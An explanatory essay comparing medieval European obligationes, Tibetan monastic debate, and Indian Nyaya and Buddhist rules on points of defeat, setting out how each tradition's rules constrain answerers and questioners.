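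He was not troubled by this, because "proving" a statement in an obligatio only means getting the answerer to grant it. Nobody was supposed to conclude that the answerer really was a bishop. But the example shows how little consistency guarantees. The answerer makes no logical mistake and answers truthfully whenever the rules allow it, yet the questioner can lead him from one false commitment to almost any other falsehood.

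### Swyneshed ignores the earlier answers

Roger Swyneshed, who wrote his treatise between 1330 and 1335, objected that a questioner could force the answerer to concede these falsehoods, and that the answerer might have to change his reply when a statement was repeated. He solved both problems by counting a statement as relevant only if it or its opposite follows from the positum alone. The answerer replies to every other statement according to the facts, whatever he has said before.

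Under these rules, an answerer who has accepted "You are in Rome" still grants "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", because it is irrelevant and true. He then denies "You are a bishop", because it is false and does not follow from "You are in Rome" alone. He also denies "You are not in Rome", which contradicts the positum, and so has denied both parts of an "or" statement he granted.

The same thing can happen with "and". Robert Fland, a fourteenth-century logician who described both systems, used the positum "Every man is running". The answerer grants it when the questioner puts it forward, and also grants "You are a man", which is irrelevant and true. He then denies "You are running". Burley would consider this a contradiction. A follower of Swyneshed would reply that he never granted the conjunction "Every man is running and you are a man". He would deny it because it does not follow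 from the positum alone and is false.

Swyneshed openly accepted that the answerer may have to grant three or more statements that cannot all be true. His rules still prevent the answerer from granting a statement and its direct opposite, or from denying the positum. Uckelman explains that the answers fall into two groups, those that follow from the positum and those that describe the actual facts. Each group is consistent, and contradictions appear only when the two are combined. This makes the system less absurd than it looks, though Swyneshed himself does not defend it this way.

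Uckelman thinks the greater drawback of Swyneshed's version is that little disputation remains. Since no answer affects any other, the questioner could write down all his statements, hand over the list and leave. She compares Burley's version to an oral examination, in which the examiner takes earlier answers into account, and Swyneshed's to a written one.

Fland told answerers to choose whichever system they preferred. Richard Lavenham adopted Swyneshed's later in the century, while Ralph Strode heatedly rejected parts of it. By the end of the fourteenth century, most logicians had returned to Burley's approach.

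### Kilvington asks what would be true

Richard Kilvington had already criticised Burley's rules in the mid-1320s, in a collection of logical puzzles called the *Sophismata*. In one puzzle, the answerer must suppose that he knows whether the king is sitting, which means that if the king is sitting, he knows it, and if the king is not sitting, he knows that. The supposition doesn't settle whether the king is sitting, and in reality the answerer does not know.

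Under Burley's rules, the answerer has to grant "Either you know that the king is sitting or you know that he is not." The questioner then puts forward "You know that he is not sitting." The answerer denies this as irrelevant and false, since he does not know whether the king is sitting. It follows from his two answers that he knows the king is sitting, and therefore that the king is sitting. If the questioner had put forward "You know that he is sitting" instead, the same reasoning would have shown that the king was not sitting, so what the answerer must concede depends on which proposition the questioner puts forward first.

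Kilvington traced the fault to the rule that the answerer responds to irrelevant statements according to the actual facts, even though those facts might be different if the positum were true. His example is a variant of Burley's. The positum is again "You are in Rome", and the questioner puts forward "'You are in Rome' and 'You are a bishop' are alike in truth-value", meaning that both are true or both are false.

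Suppose the positum is "You are in Rome", and the answerer is then asked to grant that "You are in Rome" and "You are a bishop" are alike in truth value. By Burley's rules he grants this, because both sentences are in fact false. Since he is already committed to being in Rome, he must then grant that he is a bishop. Kilvington replies that someone who really was in Rome would not grant that the two sentences were alike unless he was a bishop. If the positum were true, the first sentence would be true and the second would still be false, so the answerer should deny both that they are alike and that he is a bishop.

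The same rule solves the earlier version. If the answerer were in Rome and not a bishop, "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop" would be false, so he denies it. The order of the statements no longer matters, because every answer describes the same imagined situation. In the puzzle about the king, the answerer has to doubt both "You know that he is sitting" and "You know that he is not". He is not actually in doubt, because he knows that he doesn't know. Kilvington argues that saying "I doubt it" under the rules need not express actual doubt, just as the answerer can grant a statement without believing it.

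In the 1330s an anonymous logician, whose treatise survives in a manuscript at Merton College, Oxford, developed a similar idea into a full set of rules, but it did not catch on. William Heytesbury, also at Merton, rejected Kilvington's change in 1335. He considered an answerer who is supposed to believe firmly that the king is in London. The answerer doubts "The king is in London" because he has no way of telling. Kilvington would have him also doubt "You know that the king is in London", since it would follow if the king were in London. Heytesbury has him deny it because it is irrelevant and in fact false.

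People can disagree about what would be true under a supposition, and neither Kilvington's objection nor Heytesbury's reply removes this practical difficulty. Suppose the answerer has accepted, for the disputation, that he is in Rome, and the questioner asks whether he crossed the Alps on the way. He might have come by sea or been born there. Neither logic nor the actual facts in Oxford settle the question.

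Read (2015), in *Richard Kilvington and the Theory of Obligations*, also doubts that Kilvington meant to reform the obligatio. Following the historian Angel d'Ors, he argues that Kilvington was explaining why its rules were unsuitable for his puzzles. The rule is Kilvington's either way, but he may never have intended it for a student defending a positum.

| | Burley | Swyneshed | Kilvington |
|---|---|---|---|
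| What the answerer checks a statement against | The positum and his earlier grants and denials | The positum alone | What would be true if the positum were true |
| "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop" | Grant | Grant | Deny |
| "You are a bishop", put forward next | Grant | Deny | Deny |
| Does the order of statements matter? | Yes | No | No |
| Are the answers consistent as a set? | Yes, if he applies the rules correctly | Not always | Yes, if he keeps to one imagined situation |
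| Main gain | He never has to contradict himself | He has only the positum to remember | His answers are consistent in any order |
| Main loss | The questioner can lead him to almost any falsehood | He may grant statements that cannot all be true | Nobody may know what would be true |

The Rome example shows that no set of rules can require the answerer to respond to irrelevant statements according to the facts, disregard the order of statements, and keep his answers consistent with the positum. Under the first two conditions, he must grant "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop" and deny "You are a bishop", because he would give each answer if that statement came first. Together, these answers contradict the positum, "You are in Rome". Burley avoids the contradiction by letting the order matter, and Kilvington by letting the answerer depart from the facts. Swyneshed keeps both conditions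 and accepts the contradiction.

### Fixing what a word means

Kilvington noticed another way to avoid the conclusion in the Rome example. The statement that two sentences are alike in truth-value is about the sentences, whose meanings can change. If the words "You are in Rome" did not have their usual meaning, the sentence could be true even though you were not in Rome.

In an institutio, also called impositio, the questioner gives a word or a whole sentence a new meaning that lasts for the disputation. In one of Lavenham's examples, "man" means the same as "donkey". The new meaning can also be partly hidden, as when "Marcus" names either Socrates or Plato and the answerer does not know which. The questioner can combine an institutio with a positum, so that the answerer has to keep track of both the new meaning and his commitments.

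Some definitions make a correct answer impossible. In one of Burley's puzzles, *A* means "ass" in a true statement, "man" in a false one, and "man or not a man" in a doubtful one. The questioner puts forward "You are *A*". If the answerer grants it as true, he grants that he is an ass. If he denies it as false, he denies that he is a man. If he doubts it, he doubts whether he is either a man or not a man, which nobody can doubt. Burley's solution is that the answerer should never accept an institutio in which a word's meaning depends on whether the sentence containing it is true.

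Burley is similarly cautious about definitions that depend on a later move. Suppose *A* is to mean the first thing the questioner puts forward, and the questioner begins with "*A* is false". That statement is true if and only if it is false. Burley lets the answerer accept such a definition only on condition that the first statement is something *A* can mean.

Logicians also disagreed about how a new meaning assigned by an institutio should affect the answers, such as how many legs a lion has if "leg" now covers tails. Swyneshed held that the answerer should reply as he would have done without the new meaning, unless the statement is about the words themselves. In his view, even if "You are a donkey" now means that God exists, the answerer must deny that he is a donkey. But he must grant "'You are a donkey' is true", because that statement is about the sentence, which now expresses something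 true.

There was a simpler way to handle ordinary ambiguity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, later authors, including William of Ockham, sometimes let the answerer reply "I distinguish". He then had to separate the senses and grant, deny or doubt the statement in each one. This is close to Aristotle's rule for ambiguous questions, and the answerer has to notice the ambiguity himself. An institutio settles the meaning before the first answer, so he cannot later claim to have meant something else.

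### What was the exercise for?

Medieval logicians wrote much more about how to conduct an obligatio than about its purpose. The facts were not in dispute, since both sides knew that the answerer was not in Rome. Modern scholars have proposed several explanations of the purpose, and each fits some of the rules better than others.

In *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (2005), Dutilh Novaes treats the obligatio as a game that the answerer loses by conceding a contradictory set of statements and wins by staying consistent until time runs out. This fits Burley's rules very well, but under Swyneshed's rules an answerer can reply perfectly and still end up with a contradictory set. In *Roger Swyneshed's obligationes* (2006), Dutilh Novaes concludes that Swyneshed's version was a different game, which tested whether the answerer could recognise what follows from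 the positum. The consistency reading also doesn't explain why Burley's rules forbid the answerer from doubting everything, which would keep him consistent.

Norman Kretzmann and Paul Spade proposed that an obligatio was a way of reasoning about counterfactuals, or what would be the case if the positum were true and everything else stayed as close as possible to reality. Their reading explains why the answerer goes back to the facts when a statement is irrelevant. It has trouble with Burley's proof about the bishop, because nobody thinks that a man in Oxford would be a bishop if he were in Rome. The answers also depend on what the answerer knows, which has no effect on what would happen in Rome. Uckelman adds that one person can reason about an imaginary situation alone, so the reading does not explain why an obligatio needed two people.

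Kilvington's rule is the best evidence for the counterfactual reading, but if Read is right, it shows that the usual rules had some other purpose. A less studied kind of obligatio, *sit verum*, supports the reading better. An early thirteenth-century treatise from Paris contrasts it with positio, using the example of the Antichrist, who the author believed did not yet exist. If "The Antichrist exists" is merely the positum, the answerer rejects "The Antichrist is white" as false, because someone who does not exist has no colour. Under *sit verum*, he treats the Antichrist's existence as a fact and replies "Prove it!", because an existing Antichrist might or might not be white. This second reply is how someone would reason about a situation in which the Antichrist existed, so the counterfactual reading may be right about some kinds of obligatio and wrong about ordinary positio.

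Other scholars take the name more literally and see an obligatio as a study of how people manage their commitments in conversation. Each answer limits what the speaker may say next, as in ordinary argument. Uckelman (2013) notes that Charles Hamblin, who designed formal rules for dialogue in 1970, cited obligationes as an inspiration. But in *Reasoning About Obligations in Obligationes*, Uckelman observes that the treatises often have little to do with obligation or commitment as modern logicians understand them, and that it is at first unclear what the "obligation" is. Swyneshed's rules are again hard to fit to this reading, because under them the positum is the only commitment that affects later answers.

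The anonymous logician from Merton College had a more modest explanation, which Read accepts. The exercise trains the answerer to remember what he has granted and denied, so that a questioner cannot trick him by piling up statements until he loses track. The logician compares him to a liar, who needs a good memory to keep his story straight. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry fairly objects that calling obligationes exercises doesn't explain why the skill was worth having. Training in memory and attention is a plausible answer for Burley's version, in which every grant and denial can affect a later reply, but it explains much less about Swyneshed's, in which the answerer has only one statement to remember.

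## How does Tibetan monastic debate force a definite answer?

The answerer in a Tibetan monastic debate must quickly accept the questioner's conclusion, reject the reason for it, or deny that the conclusion follows. He cannot reply that he doubts a statement, as the answerer in a medieval obligatio sometimes could. He also has more to defend, because his thesis is supposed to be true, whereas a student in an obligatio might defend a statement he knew was false, such as that he was in Rome.

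Monks of the Geluk school, the dominant order of Tibetan Buddhism since the seventeenth century, still debate in this way. Hugon (2011), in *Philosophical argumentation in the Tibetan Buddhist tradition*, thinks that monasteries were probably teaching through debate before the end of the twelfth century, because the philosopher Sakya Pandita (1182–1251) complained that such exercises were not proper debates. Dreyfus (2003), who practised debate for twelve years and became the first Westerner to earn the highest Geluk degree, describes the modern practice in *The Sound of Two Hands Clapping*.

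### Before the argument starts

In an individual debate, two monks pair off in the courtyard. The answerer sits and the questioner stands in front of him. In a formal debate, one or two answerers face a whole class or monastery, and anyone present can join in the questioning. A pre-1959 timetable for one college of Sera monastery, near Lhasa, includes at least eight hours of debate a day during the debating sessions.

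The questioner first calls on Manjushri, the bodhisattva of wisdom, and then asks a question to draw out a thesis. Before attacking it, he may ask what the answerer means by certain words. The two monks need common ground to argue from, and Dreyfus considers finding it one of the most delicate parts of a debate, especially when they come from different monasteries or traditions. The answerer tries to guess the questioner's real point, while the questioner tries to hide it. He speaks almost too quietly for the audience to hear and bends forward as if out of humility, partly to make the answerer feel safe.

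A Tibetan questioner asks the answerer what a word means, whereas in a medieval institutio the questioner assigned the meaning himself. The answerer is then committed to that meaning as well as to his thesis. If the questioner forgets to ask about an important word, the answerer can still decide later what he meant by it.

Only the answerer is accountable for the truth of what he asserts. The questioner's points must be clear, follow from what came before and be relevant to defeating the answerer. These points don't have to be true, because the questioner is not defending a thesis.

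### Arguing from what the other side believes

The questioner argues mainly in consequences, which have the form "it follows that S is P, because it is R". A consequence rests on the claim that S is R and the claim that whatever is R is also P. Tibetan debaters call the second claim the pervasion.

Beginners learn about pervasion from colours. According to *Three Stages of bsDus grwa*, an account of the introductory course, the first lesson is called "white and red colors". Students learn that whatever is white is a colour, but not every colour is white. They also learn to distinguish a general claim, such as "whatever is red must be a colour", from a claim about one particular subject. They study consequences as a form of argument only in the last class of this first stage.

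The questioner need not believe the reason he gives. *Sa skya Paṇḍita's Classification of Arguments by Consequence* (Hugon 2018) gives an example in which the answerer can see smoke on a mountain pass but denies that there is a fire. The questioner says, "It follows that there is no smoke on the pass, because there is no fire." He takes the reason from the answerer, who does not want the conclusion because he can see the smoke. This fits Sakya Pandita's definition of a correct consequence, in which premises the opponent accepts lead to a result he does not want. The consequence can be turned around into a direct argument that there must be a fire, because there is smoke.

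### The three permitted answers

Dreyfus explains the answers with examples about dogs. Suppose the questioner says, "It follows that all dogs are intelligent because they are primates." The answerer replies, "The reason is not established," because dogs are not primates. He may well believe that dogs are intelligent, but he has rejected this argument for that belief.

The questioner might instead say, "It follows that all dogs are primates because they are mammals." Dogs are mammals, but many mammals are not primates, so the answerer replies, "There is no pervasion." If the questioner had said that all dogs are animals because they are mammals, the answerer could have said, "I accept."

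Perdue, in *Tibetan Buddhist Debate*, translates these replies into Western logical terms. "The reason is not established" denies the minor premise, that S is R. "There is no pervasion" denies the major premise, that whatever is R is P. "I accept" grants the argument and its conclusion.

No other answer is needed, because if S is R and whatever is R is P, then S must be P. An answerer who won't accept the conclusion therefore has to dispute one of the premises, and everyone can tell from his reply which one it is. They couldn't tell that from a reply such as "It's more complicated than that."

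If the answerer rejects a premise, the questioner can make that premise the conclusion of a new consequence and support it with a further reason. He may also quote an authoritative text, although under a rule of Buddhist logic a quotation cannot prove something that can be established in another way. The answerer can also often weaken a quotation by reinterpreting it. Appealing to one's teacher is worse, and monks treat it as an admission that the speaker cannot think for himself.

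Aristotle's answerer had to name an exception when he refused a well-supported generalisation. A Tibetan answerer can say "There is no pervasion" without naming one, which makes refusing easier and leaves more of the arguing to the questioner.

The same answers appear in the textbooks that monks study before they debate. In *Debate Manuals (Yig cha) in dGe lugs Monastic Colleges*, Newland translates a passage by Jamyang Shepa (1648–1721), who wrote the manuals of one college at Drepung monastery. The passage concerns "worldly conventionalities", the Indian philosopher Candrakirti's phrase for things as ordinary people take them to be. Jamyang Shepa argues that "worldly" merely describes these things and does not distinguish them from an unworldly kind.

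An imaginary opponent replies that worldly conventionalities then do not divide into real and unreal ones, because "worldly" is merely descriptive. He also tries to stop Jamyang Shepa from accepting this conclusion by pointing out that Jamyang Shepa makes the same division when explaining another of Candrakirti's books. Jamyang Shepa gives the no-pervasion answer, that the reason does not entail the conclusion. Because he is writing a book, he can then explain himself at length and quote Candrakirti in support, which a monk in the courtyard has much less freedom to do.

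### Bad questions and slow answers

The answerer has to choose one of the three answers only if the questioner poses a well-formed consequence. Otherwise he can object that "the subject is faulty". In Dreyfus's example, a questioner asks whether humans have male or female sexual organs, and the answerer can't reply until he knows which humans are meant. The answerer can also object to a loaded question, such as "Did you bring back the computer you stole?", because any direct answer would imply that he stole it.

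This exception serves much the same purpose as Aristotle's rule for ambiguous questions and has a similar weakness, since it protects an answerer only if he notices the problem before answering. An evasive answerer could also call a good question faulty. No referee rules on the objection, so only the questioner and the listeners can stop him, by refusing to take it seriously.

Questioners are willing to refuse explanations. An answerer in trouble often tries to interrupt the flow of consequences by saying, "What I really mean is..." The questioner may reply that he needn't say much and that one of the three answers will do, or may pretend that the answerer is a great teacher about to give a sermon. Most answerers then go back to the three answers.

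This seems to conflict with another part of Dreyfus's account, in which a good answerer escapes contradictions by drawing finer and finer distinctions. The two are consistent if he draws those distinctions through his answers. Suppose the questioner argues that a building is safe because it is new. An answerer who thinks being new is different from being safe can draw that distinction by saying, "There is no pervasion," which also commits him to the claim that something new can be unsafe. If he had instead explained what he meant, he might not have committed himself to anything.

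If the defender hesitates, the questioner presses him by clapping three times in rhythm and shouting "*chir, chir, chir*", meaning "why". In a formal debate the audience joins in. If he still says nothing, they may ask whether he is absorbed in meditation. The questioner then supplies the missing information or puts the point more simply, until the answer is hard to avoid. If that fails, a member of the audience is likely to answer for him, which is humiliating.

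The pressure discourages stalling, but it doesn't improve the answer. A careful monk may accept a claim that he would have rejected after a minute's thought. This may not matter much in training, since he can defend the same thesis again the next day.

### How old is the mountain?

Dreyfus shows how the rules work together in an example debate about impermanence, which Buddhists define as being momentary. The questioner first asks whether the "moment" in this definition is brief or longer, and the answerer says it is brief.

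The questioner can now begin by stating what debaters call the root consequence, "It follows that things last only a short moment, because they are momentary." This consequence contains the answerer's own explanation of "momentary", and for the rest of the debate the questioner tries to make him contradict that explanation.

The answerer cannot comfortably say that the reason is not established, because Buddhists hold that all things are momentary. He also cannot say that there is no pervasion, because if being momentary means lasting only a short moment, then whatever is momentary must last only that long. He therefore accepts the consequence, which agrees with a classical interpretation of the Buddhist doctrine.

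The questioner points to a mountain and says it follows that this mountain lasts only a short moment, because it is momentary. If the answerer accepts this too, the questioner can object that the mountain has been there for millions of years. He can also ask whether the answerer has ever seen an object or a person older than a moment.

The questioner could try to win here by making the answerer look ridiculous. Debaters prefer not to finish this way, because a blatant absurdity is hard to tell from a true statement that sounds odd. For example, a determined answerer might insist that what people call one old mountain is really a rapid succession of short-lived ones, which is a serious philosophical position.

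In Dreyfus's example, the answerer is less determined and admits that some objects are older than a moment. The questioner then argues that the mountain lasts longer than a moment because it is older than a moment. The answerer may try to draw a distinction, replying that being older than a moment does not imply lasting longer than one. The questioner has to refute this distinction before he can go on.

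If the questioner succeeds, he repeats the root consequence, that things last only a short moment because they are momentary. This time the answerer can't accept it, because he has granted that the mountain lasts longer.

The answerer may say that the reason is not established, which means denying that things are momentary. The questioner can jeer, "I thought you were a Buddhist!" The answerer can retort that he knows how the great masters would defend the doctrine but wants to see whether the questioner can. A new debate then begins, in which the questioner has to make the answerer take back his denial.

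If the questioner wins that debate as well, the only answer left is "There is no pervasion." That answer contradicts the explanation of "momentary" that the answerer gave at the start of the debate. The questioner announces, "The root thesis is finished." He usually claps palm against palm, but here he strikes his left palm with the back of his right hand to show that the answerer has contradicted himself.

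The answerer has lost because he committed himself to three claims that cannot all be true: all things are momentary, momentary things last only a short moment, and the mountain lasts longer. The rules left him to choose which to give up. The questioner has not shown that the answerer's explanation is false, since the mistake may have been what he conceded about the mountain.

### "Tsa!" and the three circles

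Debaters use shorter calls to mark smaller victories. Perdue reports that the questioner shouts "*Tsa!*", or "finished", when the answerer contradicts something he said earlier in the debate, and shouts it three times if the answerer contradicts his original thesis.

When the questioner considers an answer false, he circles the answerer's head three times with his right hand and screams, "These are the three circles." In a formal debate the whole crowd may join in. In the final examinations the answerer wears a hat, which the questioner can grab and use to make the circles.

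The circles stand for three conditions that together leave an answerer with no consistent reply. Suppose the questioner says, "It follows that sound is not produced, because it is permanent." This consequence traps someone who believes that sound is permanent, that nothing permanent is produced, and that sound is produced:

- If he accepts the consequence, he contradicts his belief that sound is produced.
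- If he says that the reason is not established, he contradicts his belief that sound is permanent.
- If he says that there is no pervasion, he contradicts his belief that nothing permanent is produced.

Someone who holds only two of these beliefs can still avoid contradicting himself. For instance, if he thinks that sound is permanent and was never produced, he can accept the consequence. The questioner therefore needs all three beliefs on record before stating the consequence. The answerer in the mountain debate was similarly committed once he had granted that the mountain lasts longer than a moment.

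In practice, monks shout about the three circles whenever they think an answer is wrong, even if these conditions don't hold. The audience can often learn from the call only that the questioner is confident.

### Sakya Pandita's four answers

An answerer who says "There is no pervasion" may mean that the reason leaves the conclusion open or that it rules the conclusion out. The Indian logician Dharmakirti (seventh century or earlier) required answerers to say which they meant. Dreyfus regards the use of a single answer for both as a Tibetan invention.

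Sakya Pandita wanted to keep the Indian version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sakya Paṇḍita* says he had studied for years with Indian and Kashmiri teachers and spoke disparagingly of "Tibetan" innovations. Jamtsho (2026) explains in *Who Deserves to Be Punished during a Formal Debate* that Sakya Pandita's system also has answers for agreement and for an unestablished reason. But it replaces "There is no pervasion" with two answers, "uncertain" for a reason that does not entail the conclusion and "contradictory" for one incompatible with it.

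The examples below extend the ones about dogs. The answerer in each case knows what a dog is.

| The questioner says it follows that | Geluk answer | Sakya Pandita's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs are animals, because they are mammals | I accept | Agreement |
| Dogs are intelligent, because they are primates | The reason is not established | Unestablished |
| Dogs are primates, because they are mammals | There is no pervasion | Uncertain |
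| Dogs are reptiles, because they are mammals | There is no pervasion | Contradictory |

Splitting the answer gives the questioner more to challenge. In the last example, an answerer who says "contradictory" claims that no mammal is a reptile. Since he also grants that dogs are mammals, he is committed to saying that dogs are not reptiles. The questioner could refute him with a single mammal that is a reptile, if there were one.

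"Uncertain" commits the answerer to less. He has said only that being a mammal does not settle whether something is a primate, so he may still believe that dogs are primates or that they are not. To refute him, the questioner must show that every mammal is a primate, or that none is. With the Geluk answer, the questioner does not know which of these two positions he is attacking, and the answerer can put off deciding.

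The split also requires the answerer to know more. He may see that an argument is bad without knowing whether its reason rules out the conclusion or merely fails to prove it. If he has to choose under pressure, he may claim more than he knows. The Geluk answer lets him reject the inference without saying which is true.

Sakya Pandita's recommendation did not catch on. Even monasteries outside the Geluk school kept the three answers. Dreyfus takes this as a sign of how thoroughly the debating style of Sangpu, an influential early monastery, had spread through Tibet.

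### Who decides who has won?

The treatises on debate provide for an arbiter, whose job, Jamtsho explains, is to judge between the two sides, but courtyard debate has no formal role for one. Dreyfus suggests that this may be because a direct contradiction is so easy to detect. When the answerer in the mountain debate finally says that there is no pervasion, a listener who remembers how he explained "momentary" at the start can see that the answerer has lost, even without a theory of time.

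This is convincing for the last step, but earlier steps needed more judgement. Somebody had to decide whether an object older than a moment must also have lasted longer than a moment, which is not obvious. The answerer decided this himself when he gave up trying to tell the two apart. The debate needed no expert witness because the answerer's admissions took the place of a judge's rulings.

When an answerer refuses to make the admissions, nobody has the authority to make them for him. If the questioner fails to produce a contradiction, the debate ends in stalemate. The questioner may instead make the answerer look foolish, but no rule defines what counts as foolish. In both cases participants and listeners judge for themselves who did better, and they often disagree.

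A questioner can also run out of things to say. This is only mildly embarrassing in an individual debate, but in a formal one he may stand speechless before a large audience for a couple of minutes, until the abbot or the monk in charge of discipline ends the debate. Most questioners avoid this by stammering out a few random consequences, though everyone can see that the attack has failed. The answerer may ask the questioner what has become of all his boasting. The answerer has clearly done better, but no formal rule awards him the victory.

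The rules can therefore establish that an answerer has lost, but never that he has won. An answerer can even outargue the questioner while denying something both monks believe. In another ending to the impermanence debate, the answerer successfully maintains that not all things are impermanent. He then jokes that Dharmakirti was fortunately smarter than the questioner, or there would be no Buddhists left. An answerer is supposed to be accountable for the truth of what he says, but the only formal way to defeat him is to show that he is inconsistent.

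### Jokes, anger and theatre

A Tibetan debate is also a performance. Once the questioner thinks he has enough to win, he straightens up, wraps his upper robe around his waist, and speaks and claps more loudly. Several monks may shove one another to get their questions in. Laypeople and monks who can't follow the argument come to enjoy the spectacle.

Dreyfus thinks the theatre helps the monks reason. The questions are often so technical that they're hard to get excited about, and some theatre brings out energy and concentration that the subject alone would not. Much of the anger is part of the act. As one monk put it, "We look angry when we are debating, but we are not angry."

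Some of the hostility is real. A clever insult in front of hundreds of monks can give its target a nickname for life. Dreyfus occasionally saw debaters lose their tempers or try to humiliate an opponent, and he heard teachers deplore it. He considers such cases rare and never saw a debate come to blows, although other writers report that some did. Dreyfus loved debating, but he also had twelve years to observe its problems.

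The sociologist Kenneth Liberman, who spent three years at Tibetan monastic universities and filmed debates there, argues that their formal structure both strengthens and constrains the monks' thinking. Dreyfus agrees that strict rules make the debates orderly and clear, but he doubts that any formula can fully describe the practice. The rules specify which replies are allowed and which statements contradict each other, but they do not explain why one questioner can unsettle an answerer with a joke when another, using the same argument, cannot.

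When a defender denies that things are momentary, the questioner may joke, "I thought you were a Buddhist!" This gives no reason to think that things are momentary, but it may embarrass the defender into withdrawing his denial. If he keeps his nerve and challenges the questioner to prove the doctrine, the questioner has to find an argument in front of the crowd.

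## Which faults lost a debate in India and Tibet?

In a Tibetan courtyard debate, the answerer loses by contradicting himself, but no formal rule penalizes a questioner who runs out of things to say. Older Indian manuals listed points of defeat (*nigrahasthana*), faults for which either side could lose the debate. A Tibetan logician later added points of defeat for the arbiter.

The best-known list of faults is in the *Nyaya-sutra*, the founding text of Nyaya, a Hindu school of philosophy that specialised in logic and debate. Scholars have dated the text anywhere from the Buddha's lifetime to about AD 600. Jha translates it, with a commentary by Vatsyayana, in *Gautama's Nyayasutras*. As in the Islamic debates, the answerer argues for a thesis and the questioner objects. The *Nyaya-sutra* traces every defeat to misunderstanding or a failure to understand, and then names 22 kinds of defeat.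 Some are faults of presentation, such as putting the steps of an argument in the wrong order or repeating oneself needlessly. Most of the others involve commitment or evasion.

### Giving up or changing the thesis

Vatsyayana illustrates several points of defeat with one argument. The answerer says that sound is not eternal, because the senses can perceive it, as they can a jar. The questioner replies that the senses can also perceive a universal, the feature that all members of a kind share, and that universals are eternal. Being perceptible therefore doesn't show that sound is not eternal. The answerer can now lose in several ways:

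- He violates his thesis if he replies that the jar may be eternal too, because the jar was his example of something that is not eternal.
- He renounces his thesis if he asks, "Who says that Sound is non-eternal?"
- He shifts his thesis if he replies that universals are present everywhere, whereas sound, like a jar, is not. Vatsyayana treats this as a new thesis, and one thesis cannot prove another.

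A later commentary that Jha cites suggests that the answerer who shifts his thesis really means to narrow his reason to cover only perceptible things that are not present everywhere. He would still be defeated, because qualifying a reason after the other side has objected is a separate point of defeat, called shifting the reason.

This rule is much stricter than Aristotle's procedure, in which a questioner who meets a counterexample may exclude it and ask for the rest of his generalisation. Vatsyayana's defence of the stricter rule is weak. He takes a thesis about everything in the manifest world and argues that the answerer can't support the new reason with an independent example, since any example would be part of what the answerer is trying to prove. That is a problem for theses about everything, but it doesn't explain why someone with a narrower thesis should lose for repairing his argument.

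The answerer is also committed to the doctrines he starts from. In Vatsyayana's example, a follower of the rival Sankhya school begins by asserting that nothing that exists can cease to exist and nothing non-existent can come into existence. He then argues that the whole world comes from a single origin. When the questioner asks what an origin is, he defines it as something that stays the same while one of its characteristics ceases to exist and another comes into existence. If he admits that characteristics really do this, he contradicts his starting doctrine and loses. If he denies it, he cannot distinguish an origin from what comes out of it, and his thesis fails.

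### Changing the subject and refusing to answer

An answerer who sees that his reason is weak may try to change the subject. In Vatsyayana's example of irrelevancy, the answerer says his reason proves that sound is eternal, then explains which verbal root the word for "reason" comes from and how nouns differ from verbs and prepositions. He loses because these points, though they may be true, have no bearing on whether sound is eternal.

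A debater also loses if he says something three times and neither the audience nor his opponent understands it. Vatsyayana mentions double meanings, unusual words and hurried speech, and assumes that the speaker is using them to hide a weak argument. If the audience understands but the opponent doesn't, the opponent loses instead, so he gains nothing by pretending to be confused. But if the audience is ignorant, a debater could lose with an argument that is sound but difficult.

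It is a point of defeat if the answerer cannot restate a statement that the questioner has made three times and the audience has understood. Vatsyayana's reason is that nobody can argue against a position without first saying what it is. Translators disagree about what this fault is, though. *The Nyaya theory of Knowledge* explains it as refusing to answer a question, which would make it a more direct rule against evasion.

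An answerer who understands the objection but has no reply loses too, much like one who falls silent in an Islamic debate. A debater also loses if he breaks off the discussion by claiming to have other business and promising to continue later. Vatsyayana says that this ends the debate, and that anything the two sides say afterwards belongs to a new one.

### Faults that the other side must catch

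A debater also incurs a point of defeat if he fails to point out one that his opponent has incurred, or if he alleges one where there is none. Only the audience can raise the first of these charges, when asked who has lost, because the opponent can hardly raise it without revealing his own unnoticed fault.

Another point of defeat is answering a criticism only by saying that it applies to the other side too. Vatsyayana follows one such exchange through six steps. The answerer argues that sound is not eternal because it results from effort, like a jar. The questioner objects that effort sometimes only reveals what was already there, so the reason is inconclusive. The answerer replies that this objection is inconclusive too, and the questioner says the same of the reply. The answerer then accuses the questioner of admitting the fault in his own objection, and the questioner accuses the answerer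 of doing so first.

Neither side has established anything about sound, and by the end both are repeating themselves. The answerer could have prevented this at the third step by answering the objection with the argument that if sound already existed before anyone made an effort to produce it, something must have been hiding it, and nobody can find any such obstruction. Whether or not that argument is good, it gives the questioner something to dispute.

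### Dharmakirti's objection to winning by tricks

The Nyaya rules applied to friendly discussion, in which both sides looked for the truth, and to hostile debate, in which they tried to win. Prets (2003), in *Parley reason and rejoinder*, explains that a hostile debater could use tricks such as quibbling. The *Nyaya-sutra* compares hostile debate to thorny branches that people put around seedlings, because it protects a truth someone has learned. Vatsyayana accepts the desire to win, but not debating for profit, honour or reputation.

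The *Caraka-samhita*, an early medical treatise, contains advice for a physician who faces a weak opponent before a friendly or neutral but ignorant audience. He should speak in long, tangled sentences, laugh at his opponent repeatedly and give him no chance to speak. If the opponent challenges him, the physician can tell him to go and study for another year. Sasaki translates the passage in *Dharmakīrti's Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic*.

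The Buddhist Dharmakirti rejected all this in the *Vadanyaya*, his treatise on debate. If protecting the truth justified trickery, he argues, it would also justify attacking an opponent with fingernails, slaps or weapons, or setting him on fire. None of these would establish the truth. The proper ways to protect it are to explain a correct proof and to refute a bad one, for the benefit of other people. The people listening may understand even if the opponent does not.

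This answers anyone who thinks a trick can prove something, but it is less effective against the thorn comparison, since Nyaya authors wanted to keep learners from being misled before they understood the truth for themselves. One of them, Bhasarvajna, later granted that a person without passions has no desire to win. He still allowed such a person to enter a hostile debate when provoked, because otherwise "savage animals, such as Buddhists" might eat the sprout of knowledge. Sasaki thinks Bhasarvajna took the idea of debating to benefit others from Dharmakirti.

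Dharmakirti also replaced the list of 22 with a general rule for each side, a change that Hugon considers important. The answerer is at fault if he does not properly state what proves his thesis, and the questioner is at fault if he does not point out a real flaw. Dharmakirti thought that any other supposed point of defeat was either a case of one of these two faults or not a point of defeat.

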